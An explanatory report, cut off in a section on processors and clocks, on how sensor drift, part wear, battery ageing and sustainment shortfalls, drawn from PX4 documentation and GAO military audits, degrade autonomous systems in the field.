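# How field wear and missed maintenance change the behaviour of autonomous systems

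## What does an autonomous system need from its hardware to behave as tested?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and some weapons. Engineers evaluate such a machine in its tested configuration, meaning the exact hardware, software, calibration and state of repair it has at the time. Their results hold within an operating envelope, the conditions in which the designers intend the machine to work. These include weather, terrain, speed and the condition of the machine itself. If a drone passed its tests with new propellers and a fresh battery, engineers can't tell from those tests alone how it will fly after 400 deliveries.

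Some of an autonomous system's parts will change in the field after testing. Degradation is a gradual loss of performance in a part that still works, such as a propeller with a nicked edge. A fault is a defect that takes a part outside its specification, such as the loss of a propeller blade. A fault can occur suddenly or as the end point of degradation.

### From sensor to motor

Most autonomous systems sense, estimate, decide and act in a loop that runs many times a second. Each of these steps depends on the hardware in a different way. A small delivery drone running PX4, an open-source autopilot, is a useful example.

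The drone's inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures rotation with gyroscopes and acceleration with accelerometers. The drone also has a magnetometer for heading, a barometer for height and a satellite receiver for position. The autopilot needs IMU data at least 100 times a second, and magnetometer and height data at least five times a second.

The estimating step combines these readings into a single estimate of the drone's position, velocity and orientation. PX4 does this with a standard algorithm called an extended Kalman filter. The filter uses IMU data to predict these values a moment ahead, then corrects the prediction by moving it part of the way towards the other sensors' readings. The difference between a reading and the prediction is called a residual. If a residual exceeds a set number of standard deviations, the filter discards the reading.

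The filter also needs some values that are entered by whoever sets up the drone, namely the position of the IMU on the airframe and the delay before each sensor's data arrives. The filter runs slightly behind real time so that it can match each reading with its prediction for the moment the reading was taken, which works only if the clocks are accurate. At 15 metres a second, an error of a tenth of a second in the satellite receiver's delay puts the estimated position 1.5 metres off along the flight path. Mounting angles also matter. If the bracket of a downward-facing camera bends by one degree, a landing pad 30 metres below appears about half a metre from its true position.

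PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that the autopilot decides when to turn back by comparing the time it needs to get home with the flight time remaining. For an ordinary battery, it computes the remaining flight time from the charge level, the average current and the battery's capacity, which the operator enters by hand. PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)* recommends entering about 90% of the capacity on the label, or 4,500 milliamp-hours for a 5,000 milliamp-hour battery. Suppose the battery has since aged and now holds only 3,600, and the drone draws 15 amperes. At half charge, the autopilot computes nine minutes of flight, but the battery can supply only a little over seven. If home is eight minutes away, the drone continues its delivery without enough charge to return, unless the safety margin on the return time covers the difference.

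PX4 allows for some battery ageing. It re-estimates the battery's internal resistance during flight, which keeps the voltage-based charge reading usable as the battery degrades, and it gives the voltage more weight as the battery empties. It does not update the capacity that the user entered. PX4's developers caution that if no capacity is entered, the distance-based return never triggers and no warning appears. Only a cruder check on the charge level then protects the drone.

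In the last step, the controller commands thrust, and the motors and propellers have to deliver it. PX4 can compare the current each motor draws with the current expected for the command, and flag a motor if the difference is too large for too long. Technicians have to calibrate the thresholds for each airframe. The check is meant to catch faults such as broken propellers and seized bearings. A propeller that has lost a few per cent of its thrust could well stay within the thresholds, even though its motor has to turn faster to hold the drone up and has less in reserve for a gust.

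All four steps also need electrical power and processor time. The autopilot has settings that block take-off when processor load or certain sensor checks exceed a limit.

### Bias, noise, drift and calibration

Different kinds of sensor error need different treatment. Aceinna, a maker of navigation sensors, models a gyroscope's reading as the true value plus bias plus noise. Noise is random scatter, which averaging many readings reduces. Bias is the error that remains after averaging. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines bias as the "estimate of a systematic measurement error". Aceinna splits bias into a constant offset and a drift.

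Sensor drift is a slow change in a sensor's error while the quantity it measures stays the same. JCGM's definition of *instrumental drift* requires the change to come from the instrument itself, not from the measured quantity or a recognised outside influence. By this definition, a barometer whose altitude reading creeps as a weather front passes is not drifting, because the air pressure really did change. Engineers use the word more loosely, and PX4's developers call this case drift.

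A small sensor bias causes a growing error when software adds up readings over time. A gyroscope with an uncorrected bias of a tenth of a degree per second puts the heading off by six degrees after a minute. PX4 therefore continuously estimates the gyroscope's bias and subtracts it. Estimating a bias requires a reference to compare readings against, and the comparison isn't always possible. For example, PX4's filter can estimate the magnetometer's bias only while the drone is rotating. For the barometer, it uses satellite-derived height as the reference and treats it as free of drift.

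Calibration means measuring a sensor's errors or mounting position against a reference so that software can correct for them. JCGM divides it into two steps. The first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to known standards, and with what uncertainty. The second uses that relation to convert later readings into results. For example, a technician finds that a motionless gyroscope reads 0.3 degrees per second, and 0.3 is then subtracted from every reading in flight. This correction is accurate only while the gyroscope's error stays the same, and the calibration procedure doesn't determine how long that will be.

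Aceinna's model leaves out mounting misalignment on the assumption that calibration has already corrected it. If the mount shifts after calibration, the model has no term for the new error, so the filter will spread it across its estimates of quantities such as bias, velocity or wind.

Keeping the drone close to its tested configuration therefore takes continuing sustainment, meaning the parts, technicians, data, depots and software updates that keep equipment working after delivery. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found shortages of spare parts, skilled maintenance staff and proprietary technical data when it examined Army and Marine Corps ground vehicles (*Weapon System Sustainment*, 2025). Those are crewed vehicles such as tanks, but a drone's operator needs the same things. A maintenance gap is upkeep that the design assumes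 but that is done late, incorrectly or not at all. On the delivery drone, this might mean that nobody revised the capacity setting as the battery aged, or realigned a camera after a hard landing.

### Why a worn part can be harder to handle than a dead one

Software can easily detect when a sensor fails completely, because its data stop. If a drone's barometer fails and it carries a second, the autopilot switches to that one. By default, the PX4 autopilot runs one filter and chooses the sensors before their data reach it. Its developers say this protects against lost data, but not against data too inaccurate for the filter and the controls to compensate for.

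A drifting sensor keeps sending readings on time and in the expected range. Suppose the drone's only source of height is a barometer whose reading drifts upward by one centimetre a second. At ten readings a second, the drift adds a millimetre between readings. The filter accepts each reading and updates its estimate, so its predictions drift with the sensor and the residuals stay far too small to fail the test. After ten minutes the estimate is six metres too high, and a drone trying to hold a constant altitude has sunk by six metres.

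The test can also reject the wrong sensor. PX4's developers say vibration is the most common reason the height estimate drifts in flight. It pushes the accelerometers past their range or is too fast for them to sample properly. The filter uses the IMU only for prediction, so bad acceleration data corrupt the prediction, and the barometer's readings then differ from it. If the difference is large enough, the filter discards the healthy barometer's readings. The recommended first remedy is a mount that better isolates the autopilot from the airframe.

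An autonomous system can detect some sensor faults by comparing redundant sensors. On a drone with two inertial measurement units (IMUs) and two magnetometers, the PX4 autopilot can run four filters, one for each pairing, and use the one with the most consistent data. This catches sudden changes in an IMU's bias and stuck readings, but it requires more processing. It does little against common-cause degradation, which affects several sensors in the same way and so doesn't show up when they are compared. For example, two identical IMUs on the same hot circuit board may well age in the same way.

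Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Machines that know they are aging*, argue that most autonomy software treats the hardware as if it were still in its original condition, so capability can fall below what the software needs without triggering any conventional diagnostic. Their example is an underwater vehicle that has inspected pipelines for two years and still plans missions fit for a new machine, despite a weakened battery and drifted depth sensors. They also describe the opposite error, where a system enters a cautious safe mode too early and wastes capacity it still has. Their case is more an argument than a finding, since they mention simulations of a marine vehicle whose performance declined in this way but give no figures.

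Sudden failure can be worse than gradual degradation. A small drone that loses a motor may crash within seconds, whereas a battery that ages slowly leaves months in which to measure its decline. That time helps only if a person or a piece of software checks the battery.

### Measuring reliability

Engineers have standard measures for how often equipment breaks and how long it stays broken. Adams, in *Availability*, a short NASA primer, separates reliability, the probability that an item works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, from availability, which also takes repair into account. Availability is the share of time in which a system is fit for use. The mean time between failures is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures in those hours. With invented numbers, a drone that fails five times in 40 hours has a mean time between failures of 8 hours.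 If each repair takes 24 hours on average, the usual formula, which NCHRP, a US highway research programme, also gives, yields

availability = 8 / (8 + 24) = 25%.

Availability depends on what counts as repair time. Adams distinguishes inherent availability, which counts only the repair work itself, from operational availability, which adds scheduled maintenance and the time spent waiting for parts and paperwork. If the 24 hours consist of two hours of repair and 22 hours waiting for a motor, then, leaving scheduled maintenance aside, inherent availability is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%, and operational availability is 8 / (8 + 24), or 25%. The drone is the same in both calculations, so the difference is due to sustainment.

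If we assume a constant failure rate, the probability of running for a time *t* without failure is exp(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time between failures. With a mean of eight hours, the chance of finishing a four-hour mission is exp(−4/8), or about 61%. Most runs fail before the mean time is reached. Only 37% last the full eight hours, and half fail within about five and a half hours.

By the same arithmetic, parts must be more reliable when several machines all have to survive. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) analyses a hypothetical Mars mission in which two robots had to be working after driving six hours a day for six days. With modules whose mean times to failure were 40,000 and 50,000 hours, the team's probability of success was 0.99676, short of the required 0.99999. Meeting the requirement with better modules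 alone would have taken a mean time to failure of 13.8 million hours, but adding one spare robot was enough. Field robots on Earth fell far short of this reliability. Earlier work cited in the paper found them out of service about half the time.

All these mission figures assume a constant failure rate, but wear makes the rate rise. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, recommends the formula for the long middle period of a product's life, when the failure rate is constant and neither early failures nor wear-out is a concern. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* describes the same pattern for semiconductor parts, with a high early failure rate that falls quickly, then a steady period, then a wear-out phase in which the rate climbs. Under a constant rate, a drone that has flown 1,000 hours is as likely to finish its next mission as a new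 one. Wear makes the older drone less likely to finish, which the formula doesn't account for.

Pooled figures can hide this. For example, if half of a fleet's flying hours belong to new drones that fail once every 16 hours, and half to worn drones that fail three times as often, the fleet still averages one failure every 8 hours. The formula still gives a 61% chance of completing a four-hour mission, but the new drones finish 78% of such missions and the worn ones 47%. NIST suggests dividing the time over which a failure rate changes into short periods, each with its own constant rate. Failure rates depend on use as well as age, and *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extends the mean time to failure so that it varies with operating conditions.

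Armed forces mostly report the mission-capable rate, which is the share of time in which a military system can perform at least one of its assigned missions. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2022) uses this definition for aircraft. A system can therefore count as mission-capable even if it cannot perform all its missions. The rate for the F-35, a crewed fighter, had fallen to 44% by fiscal year 2025, and the jet could perform all its missions only 25% of the time, according to Shephard Media's *Only 25% of the US Pentagon's F-35 fleet has been fully mission capable*.

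A drone that completes every delivery but lands two metres from the pad would not register on any of these measures. It has not failed, no one knows of any repair it needs, and it counts as available. Accounting for it requires tracing how upkeep affects the condition of the hardware, how that condition affects behaviour, and how the degradation is detected and then handled. Detection is the task of a self-monitor, a function that judges from on-board data whether the system's own hardware or perception has degraded. The detection delay is the time from the start of the degradation to the alarm, and during it the drone keeps flying without adjusting for the problem. The response may be a repair or a degraded mode, which is a restricted way of operating, such as flying shorter routes or at a lower top speed until a technician has realigned the camera.

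## How much does fielded equipment decline when upkeep falls short?

Most public evidence on how fielded equipment declines comes from audits of crewed military machines. A driverless truck depends on the same kinds of suppliers, depots and technicians as a tank, so its upkeep is likely to fall short for similar reasons. The audits are less useful for predicting the consequences, because a crew can notice a rattle or a dim display and work around it.

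### The record of the military fleets

The F-35's mission-capable rate fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Its full mission-capable rate, which counts only the time when a jet can perform all its missions, fell from 38% to 25%. Over the same period, the US fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. Multiplying fleet size by the mission-capable rate gives roughly 300 usable jets at the start and 350 at the end, a gain of about 50 from some 350 additional aircraft. This estimate is rough because the rate covers only aircraft in units' possession.

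Wear accounts for only part of the fall. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop partly to scarce parts, corrosion work and new jets that the programme had accepted before their software was ready. Jets that can't fly their missions when delivered lower the rate even though they haven't degraded.

GAO's audit of 18 types of Army and Marine Corps ground vehicle covers a longer period, from fiscal year 2015 to 2024. Rates fell for all 11 Army types and for five of the seven Marine Corps types, although three of the 18 entered service in 2019 or later. No Army type reached the service's 90% goal in 2024. The Army's rate includes only vehicles that can perform all their missions, while the Marine Corps includes any vehicle that can perform at least one, so a Marine Corps Humvee with a faulty radio still counts because it can carry troops. The Pentagon withheld the rates from the public version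 of the audit, which therefore shows how many types declined but not by how much.

*Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reported that 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types missed their mission-capable goals in fiscal year 2024, 19 of them by more than ten percentage points. A missed goal is weaker evidence of decline than a falling rate, because the goal may have been too ambitious.

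The Army's decision to stop funding most vehicle overhauls is the closest thing to a test of what happens when upkeep is withdrawn. A full overhaul restores most or all of a vehicle's tolerances to the original specification, and the Army then resets the vehicle's miles and hours to zero. Army depots performed 1,278 overhauls in fiscal year 2015 and 12 in fiscal year 2024. The Stryker, a wheeled combat vehicle, had 157 overhauls in fiscal years 2016 to 2019 and three in the next five years.

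Army officials blamed cuts to overhauls for lower rates in eight of the 11 vehicle types, and a senior official said the Army had accepted the risk. Because this was not a controlled experiment, and the vehicles were also ageing and parts were running short, the size of the effect rests on the officials' judgement. It is also doubtful that the cuts saved money. Maintenance costs per vehicle nearly doubled between 2015 and 2023 for the Abrams tank, one of those eight types.

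### Why upkeep falls short

In 2024, a shortage of parts and materials was the main reason vehicles were out of action in 14 of the 18 ground fleets. More than 40 fuel tanks for the Bradley fighting vehicle were on back order, with waits of seven to nine months, because several fleets rely on the same supplier. Some Marine Corps trucks stood idle for more than 18 months for lack of armoured glass.

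The office that runs the F-35 programme found that planners had historically underestimated how many spares the fleet would need. Maintainers had also waited until parts ran out before ordering more. Defense News reported that a 2025 study by Lockheed Martin, the jet's maker, identified 48 parts that suppliers can't make enough of. The programme office wants a mission-capable rate of 80% by 2030 and estimates that this will cost $13.7 billion more than planned. Its officials expect readiness to get worse before it improves.

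New equipment can also run short of parts. The Air Force's KC-46A, a crewed tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight, entered service in 2019. Its parts have failed much earlier than planners expected, and maintainers have resorted to taking parts from other aircraft, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026). Officials attributed the failures to the design, which Boeing based on a civilian aircraft, because military use is heavier and wears parts out sooner. The same could easily happen to a drone or robot built from commercial parts, since a part's expected life applies only to the kind of use its maker assumed.

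Corrosion comes partly from climate and partly from missed maintenance. The F-35 office concluded that the programme had not supplied enough parts, equipment, data or staff to inspect for corrosion and repair it. Officials at a New Jersey base said depot workers had found corrosion on the engine mounts of every KC-46A they took apart from the base. A shortage of hangars makes corrosion worse because aircraft then stand outside.

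Shortages of skilled maintainers affected 15 of the 18 ground vehicle types. Maurer noted that only two trained technicians were available for one kind of work on the B-2 bomber. Fully staffed units can also lack skilled maintainers. One tanker base had filled all its maintenance posts, but officials there said about 75% of the staff lacked the necessary experience.

Inexperienced or hurried work can leave a machine worse than before. Tanker units reported misrouted cables, engines that had missed required maintenance, and foreign objects left inside aircraft to GAO. One crew had to make an emergency landing partly because of a depot error. On an autonomous system, a bad repair may be harder to catch than a skipped one, since the records show the machine as recently serviced.

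Software updates are also part of sustainment and can arrive late. The Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station is a gun mount that a soldier aims and fires from inside a vehicle. In April 2026, GAO reported that the Army had not finished installing an update meant to fix one of the mount's main maintenance problems. GAO estimated that finishing the installation would save more than $130 million over about 30 years. In the meantime, mounts of the same model run different software, so testing one version doesn't establish how the others behave. The F-35 fleet similarly includes several configurations that need different parts and maintenance practices.

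The F-35 office attributed its difficulties to the services' early decision to fund aircraft purchases ahead of depots and repair capacity. The effect took years to appear because new aircraft need few repairs. An organisation that buys thousands of drones in a hurry could make the same mistake.

### Repair data and the right to repair

Sometimes equipment sits unrepaired because maintainers lack the drawings or software, or the legal right to use them. *Who Controls the Wrench*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the problem to acquisition rules that encouraged the Pentagon to buy long-term support from contractors, which often left manufacturers in control of the repair data. GAO found technical-data problems in all 18 ground fleets. Army depots send some work on the Abrams, Bradley and Stryker to manufacturers, although officials said their own maintainers could do it if they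 had the data. The data packages for two other vehicles still include handmade drawings from the 1960s.

In June 2026, General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking officer in the Marine Corps, gave senators examples of long waits for repairs and parts, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). A control panel in an amphibious vehicle costs about $3,000 to replace and takes around eight months to repair through a contract, but a trained Marine could do the work in about four hours. Marines also designed a replacement antenna mast that costs $10 and takes ten hours to make. The manufacturer's version can cost more than $5,600 and take over seven months to arrive.

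Gering supports a change in the law and presumably picked striking cases. The panel is also a less clear-cut example than it looks, because the quick repair requires an original part, and even with one, the whole repair cycle could take up to a month.

Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* argues that parts shortages, not intellectual property restrictions, are the main cause of low readiness. It attributes 70% of the Bradley's readiness shortfall to missing parts. GAO's figures support that ranking, but the two causes overlap. Marine Corps officials said that missing data on two types of truck had hindered reverse-engineering of parts and added months to the approval of new ones. Records would list a truck delayed this way as waiting for parts, even though better data would have shortened the wait.

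US law on the military's right to repair its equipment was still unsettled in late October 2026. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to put right-to-repair terms into new contracts and into changes to existing ones, The Spokesman-Review reported. Later that year, contractors got a broader provision dropped from the annual defence bill during final negotiations.

Both chambers included right-to-repair provisions in their versions of the fiscal 2027 bill. The Senate's provision would widen the military's access to repair materials, hold companies accountable for falsely claiming restrictions, and let the military hire firms other than the manufacturer for repairs in wartime. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors'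 IP rights*, thought a provision would probably become law. However, right-to-repair provisions failed in the final talks the previous year, which is a reason for caution. In October, Jovovic (2026), in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, still wrote that lawmakers needed to balance military access against industry's control of its designs.

Access to data may matter even more for autonomous systems, because technicians often have to calibrate a sensor after replacing it. If they can install a new camera but can't run the manufacturer's calibration procedure, the software keeps using the old camera's mounting angles.

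### Machines without crews

Older figures for ground robots show low reliability. In the early 2000s, the roboticists Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy found mean times between failures of 6 to 20 hours and availability below 50%. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot in that range would complete a four-hour mission between 51% and 82% of the time. Availability below 50% also implies that the average outage lasted longer than the average run. Many of these robots were early, remote-controlled models, so the figures are a weak guide to current machines.

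The MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone flown by remote pilots, has done much better by the Air Force's own standard. In Maurer's testimony, it is one of only two Army or Air Force aircraft types that met their mission-capable goals in most years from 2015 to 2024, and the other is a crewed helicopter. The Reaper's record shows that an uncrewed fleet can meet its readiness goals when it is maintained like a conventional military aircraft, with technicians servicing it at a base between flights. That record is weak evidence about small drones, which may have no dedicated technicians, and about how well any drone's software handles wear.

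Uncrewed ships are harder to sustain because they may spend weeks out of reach of a technician. Crewed ships rely on repairs at sea, but in a GAO survey of Navy executive officers, 63% said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs under way with the sailors assigned to their ships. An uncrewed ship has no sailors to make repairs, so its designers have to compensate with more reliable parts or with spares that switch in automatically.

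The required reliability is high. Suppose an uncrewed ship must run for 30 days, or 720 hours, with a 90% chance of no failure that needs human hands. Under a constant failure rate, the mean time between such failures, *m*, must satisfy

exp(−720/*m*) = 0.9,

which gives about 6,800 hours. A machine with the 20-hour figure from the old robot studies would average 36 failures on the same voyage. If propulsion is the only concern and the ship has two engines, either of which can complete the voyage alone, a mean time to failure of about 1,900 hours per engine is enough. That calculation assumes the engines fail independently. Salt in a shared air intake would be a common-cause degradation, and the second engine would then add much less protection than the formula suggests.

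Combat losses are a poor measure of reliability because wear is only one of many causes. When an operator in Ukraine loses a drone's video signal, the cause may be jamming, gunfire or a failed motor, and often nobody can recover the wreck to find out. An estimate of wear based on these losses could be much too high if analysts count every lost drone as a technical failure, or too low if they attribute every lost signal to jamming. Faults that crews find before launch are a better measure, although they exclude parts that fail only under load in the air.

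### What the rates leave out

GAO's tanker report shows that mission capable rates can include impaired aircraft. A tanker's main job is to refuel other aircraft, but it can also carry cargo and evacuate patients. Under the Air Force's general definition, a tanker that can perform any one of these missions is mission capable, even if it can't refuel other aircraft.

The stricter full mission-capable rate understates how many tankers can refuel other aircraft, because it excludes those with a defect that rules out some other mission. In January 2025 the command that operates the tankers told units to list any KC-46A that couldn't refuel as not mission capable. GAO still recommended that the Air Force adopt measures and standards specific to refuelling. For an autonomous system, the equivalent would be a measure of how well it performs its main task, such as a delivery drone's landing error,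 tracked over the life of each machine.

KC-46A units complained to GAO about inaccurate sensors. They noticed the problem because people were using the equipment and comparing its output with what they expected. On a machine with no crew, an inaccurate sensor may go unreported until a self-monitor or a technician checks it.

Rates can also improve while condition gets worse. Air Force officials have discussed scheduling the tankers' depot visits every six years instead of every five, which they estimate would raise availability by about 6%. The gain would come quickly, because fewer aircraft would be in the depot, while any extra corrosion would take years to show. Corrosion inspections and repairs contributed to the F-35's falling rate in 2025, so skipping them could have made the reported rate higher.

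Suppose an operator has 100 delivery drones and ten are in the workshop, so it reports 90% availability. A technician then checks the other 90 and finds 30 with misaligned cameras. If the operator grounds those 30, availability drops to 60%, although the drones are in the same condition as the day before.

How heavily equipment is used also affects the figures. The Marine Corps' old amphibious assault vehicle had the highest mission-capable rate of the seven types GAO reviewed, which officials attributed to units driving it less as it left service. Financial incentives can affect the figures too. Between 2020 and 2023, part of Lockheed Martin's fee depended on the F-35's full mission-capable rate. According to Defense News, the company and the programme office adjusted the recorded rate upward in 19 of 39 performance periods to account for factors outside Lockheed's control. GAO estimated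 that the unadjusted rates would have earned Lockheed about half as much. The adjustments may have been fair to the contractor, but the adjusted rates no longer described the jets' condition.

### Do cheap drones need maintenance?

Cheap, expendable drones may avoid most of these problems. An attack drone that flies once, for 20 minutes, has little time to wear out its propellers and never needs a depot overhaul. Replacing a faulty one may cost less than diagnosing the fault. A unit that expects some drones to fail can also launch more to compensate.

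This is a good argument against repairing a drone that will fly only once, but a much weaker one against maintaining the stockpile, because drones bought in advance may sit in storage for months or years before they fly. Batteries age even when unused, and seals and connectors can deteriorate. The Air Force takes spare parts from retired crewed aircraft at a storage site in Arizona, but officials cautioned that not all of the parts are usable after years of exposure to the elements. Drones in sealed crates in a warehouse would be better protected, so this example shows that idle equipment can degrade but not how quickly drones do.

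Small rates of decline add up across a large stockpile. If each stored drone has a 1% chance per month of developing a serious defect, about 79% (0.99²⁴) will still be sound after two years. A stockpile of 10,000 would then contain roughly 2,100 defective drones, but the inventory would still list 10,000 unless someone tested a sample.

Launching two drones at each target would raise the chance that at least one is sound to about 95% if their defects are independent, but they may well not be. Drones from one production run can have battery cells from the same batch and spend the same months in a hot warehouse, in which case the second drone is likely to have the same weakness as the first. Testing a few drones from each batch would reveal a shared weakness, but it requires technicians, test equipment and replacement batteries. Stored drones also need software updates, and the Army's unfinished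 work on its gun mounts suggests that getting an update to every unit is hard even when the equipment is in regular use.

Many cheap drones, including those used for reconnaissance and training, fly more than once. They often have hard landings between flights, and they accumulate wear like any other aircraft.

The consequences also depend on how a neglected drone fails. If it won't start, the operator loses a launch. An armed drone with an aged battery and an outdated capacity setting may take off normally but come down well short of its target, possibly among its own side's troops or in a village.

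## How do sensors, moving parts, batteries and clocks change with use?

Readiness audits count machines that are out of action, but most parts decline for a long time before they stop a machine, and the wear produces errors in the meantime. A sensor may develop a constant offset, drift slowly from the true value, become noisier or lose range. Software can subtract a constant offset of known size, but it can't recover an object that a dirty lidar never detected.

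The form of most of these errors follows from physics, but there are few figures for how fast they develop. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the US road safety regulator, found no robust body of research on how driver assistance sensors degrade. For most parts, engineers can give only a rough timescale unless they measure the specific product.

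### Inertial sensors

The accelerometer in a small drone contains a silicon mass on springs, and the chip calculates acceleration from how far the mass moves. Bending the chip also moves the mass, which changes the bias, the error in the reading when there is no acceleration. Heat from the electronics bends the chip within minutes of switching on. Stress left over from soldering relaxes over months, and a hard landing can shift the bias at once. Manufacturers often measure the bias at several temperatures and store a correction, but the correction is based on how the chip behaved in the factory.

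A constant accelerometer bias *b* that nobody corrects produces a velocity error of *bt* after time *t*, and a position error of

½*bt*².

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity is about 0.0098 metres per second squared. After 60 seconds, the estimated position is off by ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After two minutes, the error is four times as large, about 71 metres.

Gyroscope bias can be worse, because the software needs to know which way is down in order to subtract gravity from the accelerometer's readings. If its estimate of the machine's tilt is wrong by 0.06 degrees, about a thousandth of gravity leaks into the horizontal direction. A gyroscope bias makes the tilt error grow steadily, so the position error grows with the cube of time:

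⅙*gωt*³,

where *g* is gravity and *ω* is the bias in radians per second. A bias of ten degrees an hour turns the estimate by only a sixth of a degree in a minute, but it adds about 17 metres of position error in that minute and 137 metres in two.

Both formulas assume that the machine has no other source of position data. If a drone has good satellite reception, a worn inertial sensor may cause no trouble until the drone flies under a bridge or into a building.

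### Cameras, lidar and radar

Cameras work through a window of glass or plastic, as do lidars, which measure distance with pulses of light. Grit pits the window, and wiping off dust can scratch it. Sunlight yellows some plastics. Stowe and colleagues also list fogging, contamination and low-speed collisions as causes of damage. Dirt can build up in minutes on a muddy road, while scratches usually accumulate over months or years.

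A scratch on a camera lens scatters light across the image, which lowers contrast. The effect is small in even light and much larger when the camera faces a low sun or oncoming headlights. A camera can therefore pass a workshop check and still miss a pedestrian at dusk.

Lidar light crosses the window on the way out and again on the way back. If a worn window passes 80% of the light each way, 64% of the original signal remains. The return from a surface wider than the beam falls with the square of distance, so the maximum range shrinks by the square root of 0.64, to 80%. A lidar that used to detect a dark car at 100 metres now detects it at 80. This estimate ignores haze in the air and stray light scattered by the scratches.

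Carmakers can hide a radar behind a bumper because radar waves pass through plastic that blocks visible light. A body shop that repairs the bumper with filler, metal mesh or extra paint changes the material the waves pass through. The resulting error appears in a single day and then stays roughly constant. Dirt trapped between the radar and the bumper builds up more slowly.

A radar's return from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance, so a given loss of signal shortens its range less than it would a lidar's. If a repair in front of the radar lets through half the power each way, a quarter of the signal remains and the range falls to about 71% (the fourth root of 0.25). A repair of uneven thickness can also bend the beam, so that the radar measures the wrong bearing for every object. In Stowe and colleagues' tests, road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced sensor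 range, but the effect on complete cars ranged from none to a feature shutting down.

Sensors can also degrade behind an intact window. In *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, an article mainly about cyberattacks on naval vessels, Wright (2024) describes a camera that gradually loses pixels. Wright notes that high resolution and error-correcting software can compensate for much of the loss. The output stays usable while the margin for further loss shrinks, and built-in tests that check only for outright failure tend to miss the decline.

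### Shifted mounts

Vibration loosens screws, plastic brackets slowly deform under load, and repeated heating and cooling can shift a joint out of position. These processes usually take months, but a collision or careless repair can move a sensor instantly and leave it at the new angle.

A camera that has turned sideways by an angle *θ* since calibration misplaces an object at distance *d* by *d* tan *θ*. For half a degree and 100 metres, the error is 100 × 0.0087, or about 0.9 metres. That is roughly half the width of a car, enough to make a vehicle straddling a lane line appear wholly in the wrong lane. At ten metres the error is only nine centimetres, so a quick check against a nearby target may not reveal the rotation.

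Tilting the camera up or down can have a much larger effect. Some software estimates distance from the point where an object meets the road, assuming the road is flat. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, an object 100 metres away meets the road 0.86 degrees below the horizon. With a tilt error of half a degree, the software uses 1.36 or 0.36 degrees, depending on the direction of the tilt, and computes a distance of 63 or 239 metres. Measuring distance by radar or lidar, or finding the true horizon in each image, avoids most of this error.

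A shifted mount also causes errors in matching one sensor's detections with another's. If the camera places a cyclist a metre to the left of where the lidar does, the software may track two cyclists or discard one of the detections.

### Gears, wheels and propellers

Gear teeth wear against each other and leave play between them, called backlash. When the motor reverses, it turns a little way before the load moves. The error depends on the direction of the last movement, so subtracting a constant doesn't fix it. On a robot arm one metre long, 0.2 degrees of play at the shoulder lets the hand move by 3.5 millimetres. A position sensor on the motor's side of the gears can't measure this, because the motor has reached the commanded angle.

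Wheel wear makes many ground robots overestimate how far they have travelled, because they estimate distance by multiplying the number of wheel turns by the wheel's original circumference. A wheel that has worn from a radius of 100 millimetres to 99 covers 1% less ground per turn, so the robot has travelled only 990 metres when its software computes a kilometre. If the left wheel wears faster than the right, the computed heading also drifts.

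Propellers lose thrust as sand roughens and rounds their leading edges. Thrust rises with the square of rotation speed, so a propeller that gives 5% less thrust at a given speed has to turn about 2.6% faster to hold the drone up. If a drone's motors can lift twice its weight when new, a 5% loss on every propeller reduces its reserve thrust, the amount beyond what it needs to hover, by 10%.

A chipped propeller is also out of balance. If a blade loses a tenth of a gram ten centimetres from the hub, the imbalance at 6,000 turns a minute pulls on the motor with a force of about four newtons, roughly the weight of a 400-gram object. The direction of the pull rotates 100 times a second. This vibration wears the bearings, loosens the mounts and adds noise to the accelerometer. A single bad landing can chip a blade, whereas erosion builds up over many flights, or far fewer from a sandy landing site.

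### Batteries

A lithium-ion battery loses capacity because side reactions use up lithium and leave a film on the electrodes. The film also raises the internal resistance. Heat speeds up the capacity loss. A battery is commonly considered worn out when it holds 80% of its original capacity, which many reach after several hundred to a thousand or more full charges.

A battery's internal resistance can force a drone to land while much of the charge remains. The voltage a battery delivers is its resting voltage minus current times resistance. Suppose a four-cell battery rests at 15.2 volts at about half charge. The drone it powers draws 30 amperes and has to land when the voltage falls to 13.2. If the battery is new and has a resistance of 0.04 ohms, it delivers 14.0 volts and the drone can keep flying. If age and cold have raised the resistance to 0.10 ohms, it delivers only 12.2 volts and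 the drone has to land at once.

Cold temporarily raises a battery's internal resistance, which falls again when the battery warms. Charging a lithium-ion battery below freezing can permanently reduce its capacity, because metallic lithium can form on the electrode. A crew that tests drones in a heated building could therefore miss both the temporary rise in resistance and the start of permanent capacity loss.

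### Processors and clocks

Processors slow down to avoid overheating. Dust on a fan or cooling fins makes them slow down sooner, as does ageing of the paste that carries heat away from the chip. Each slowdown comes and goes within minutes, but as the cooling deteriorates over months or years, slowdowns can begin at lower outside temperatures.

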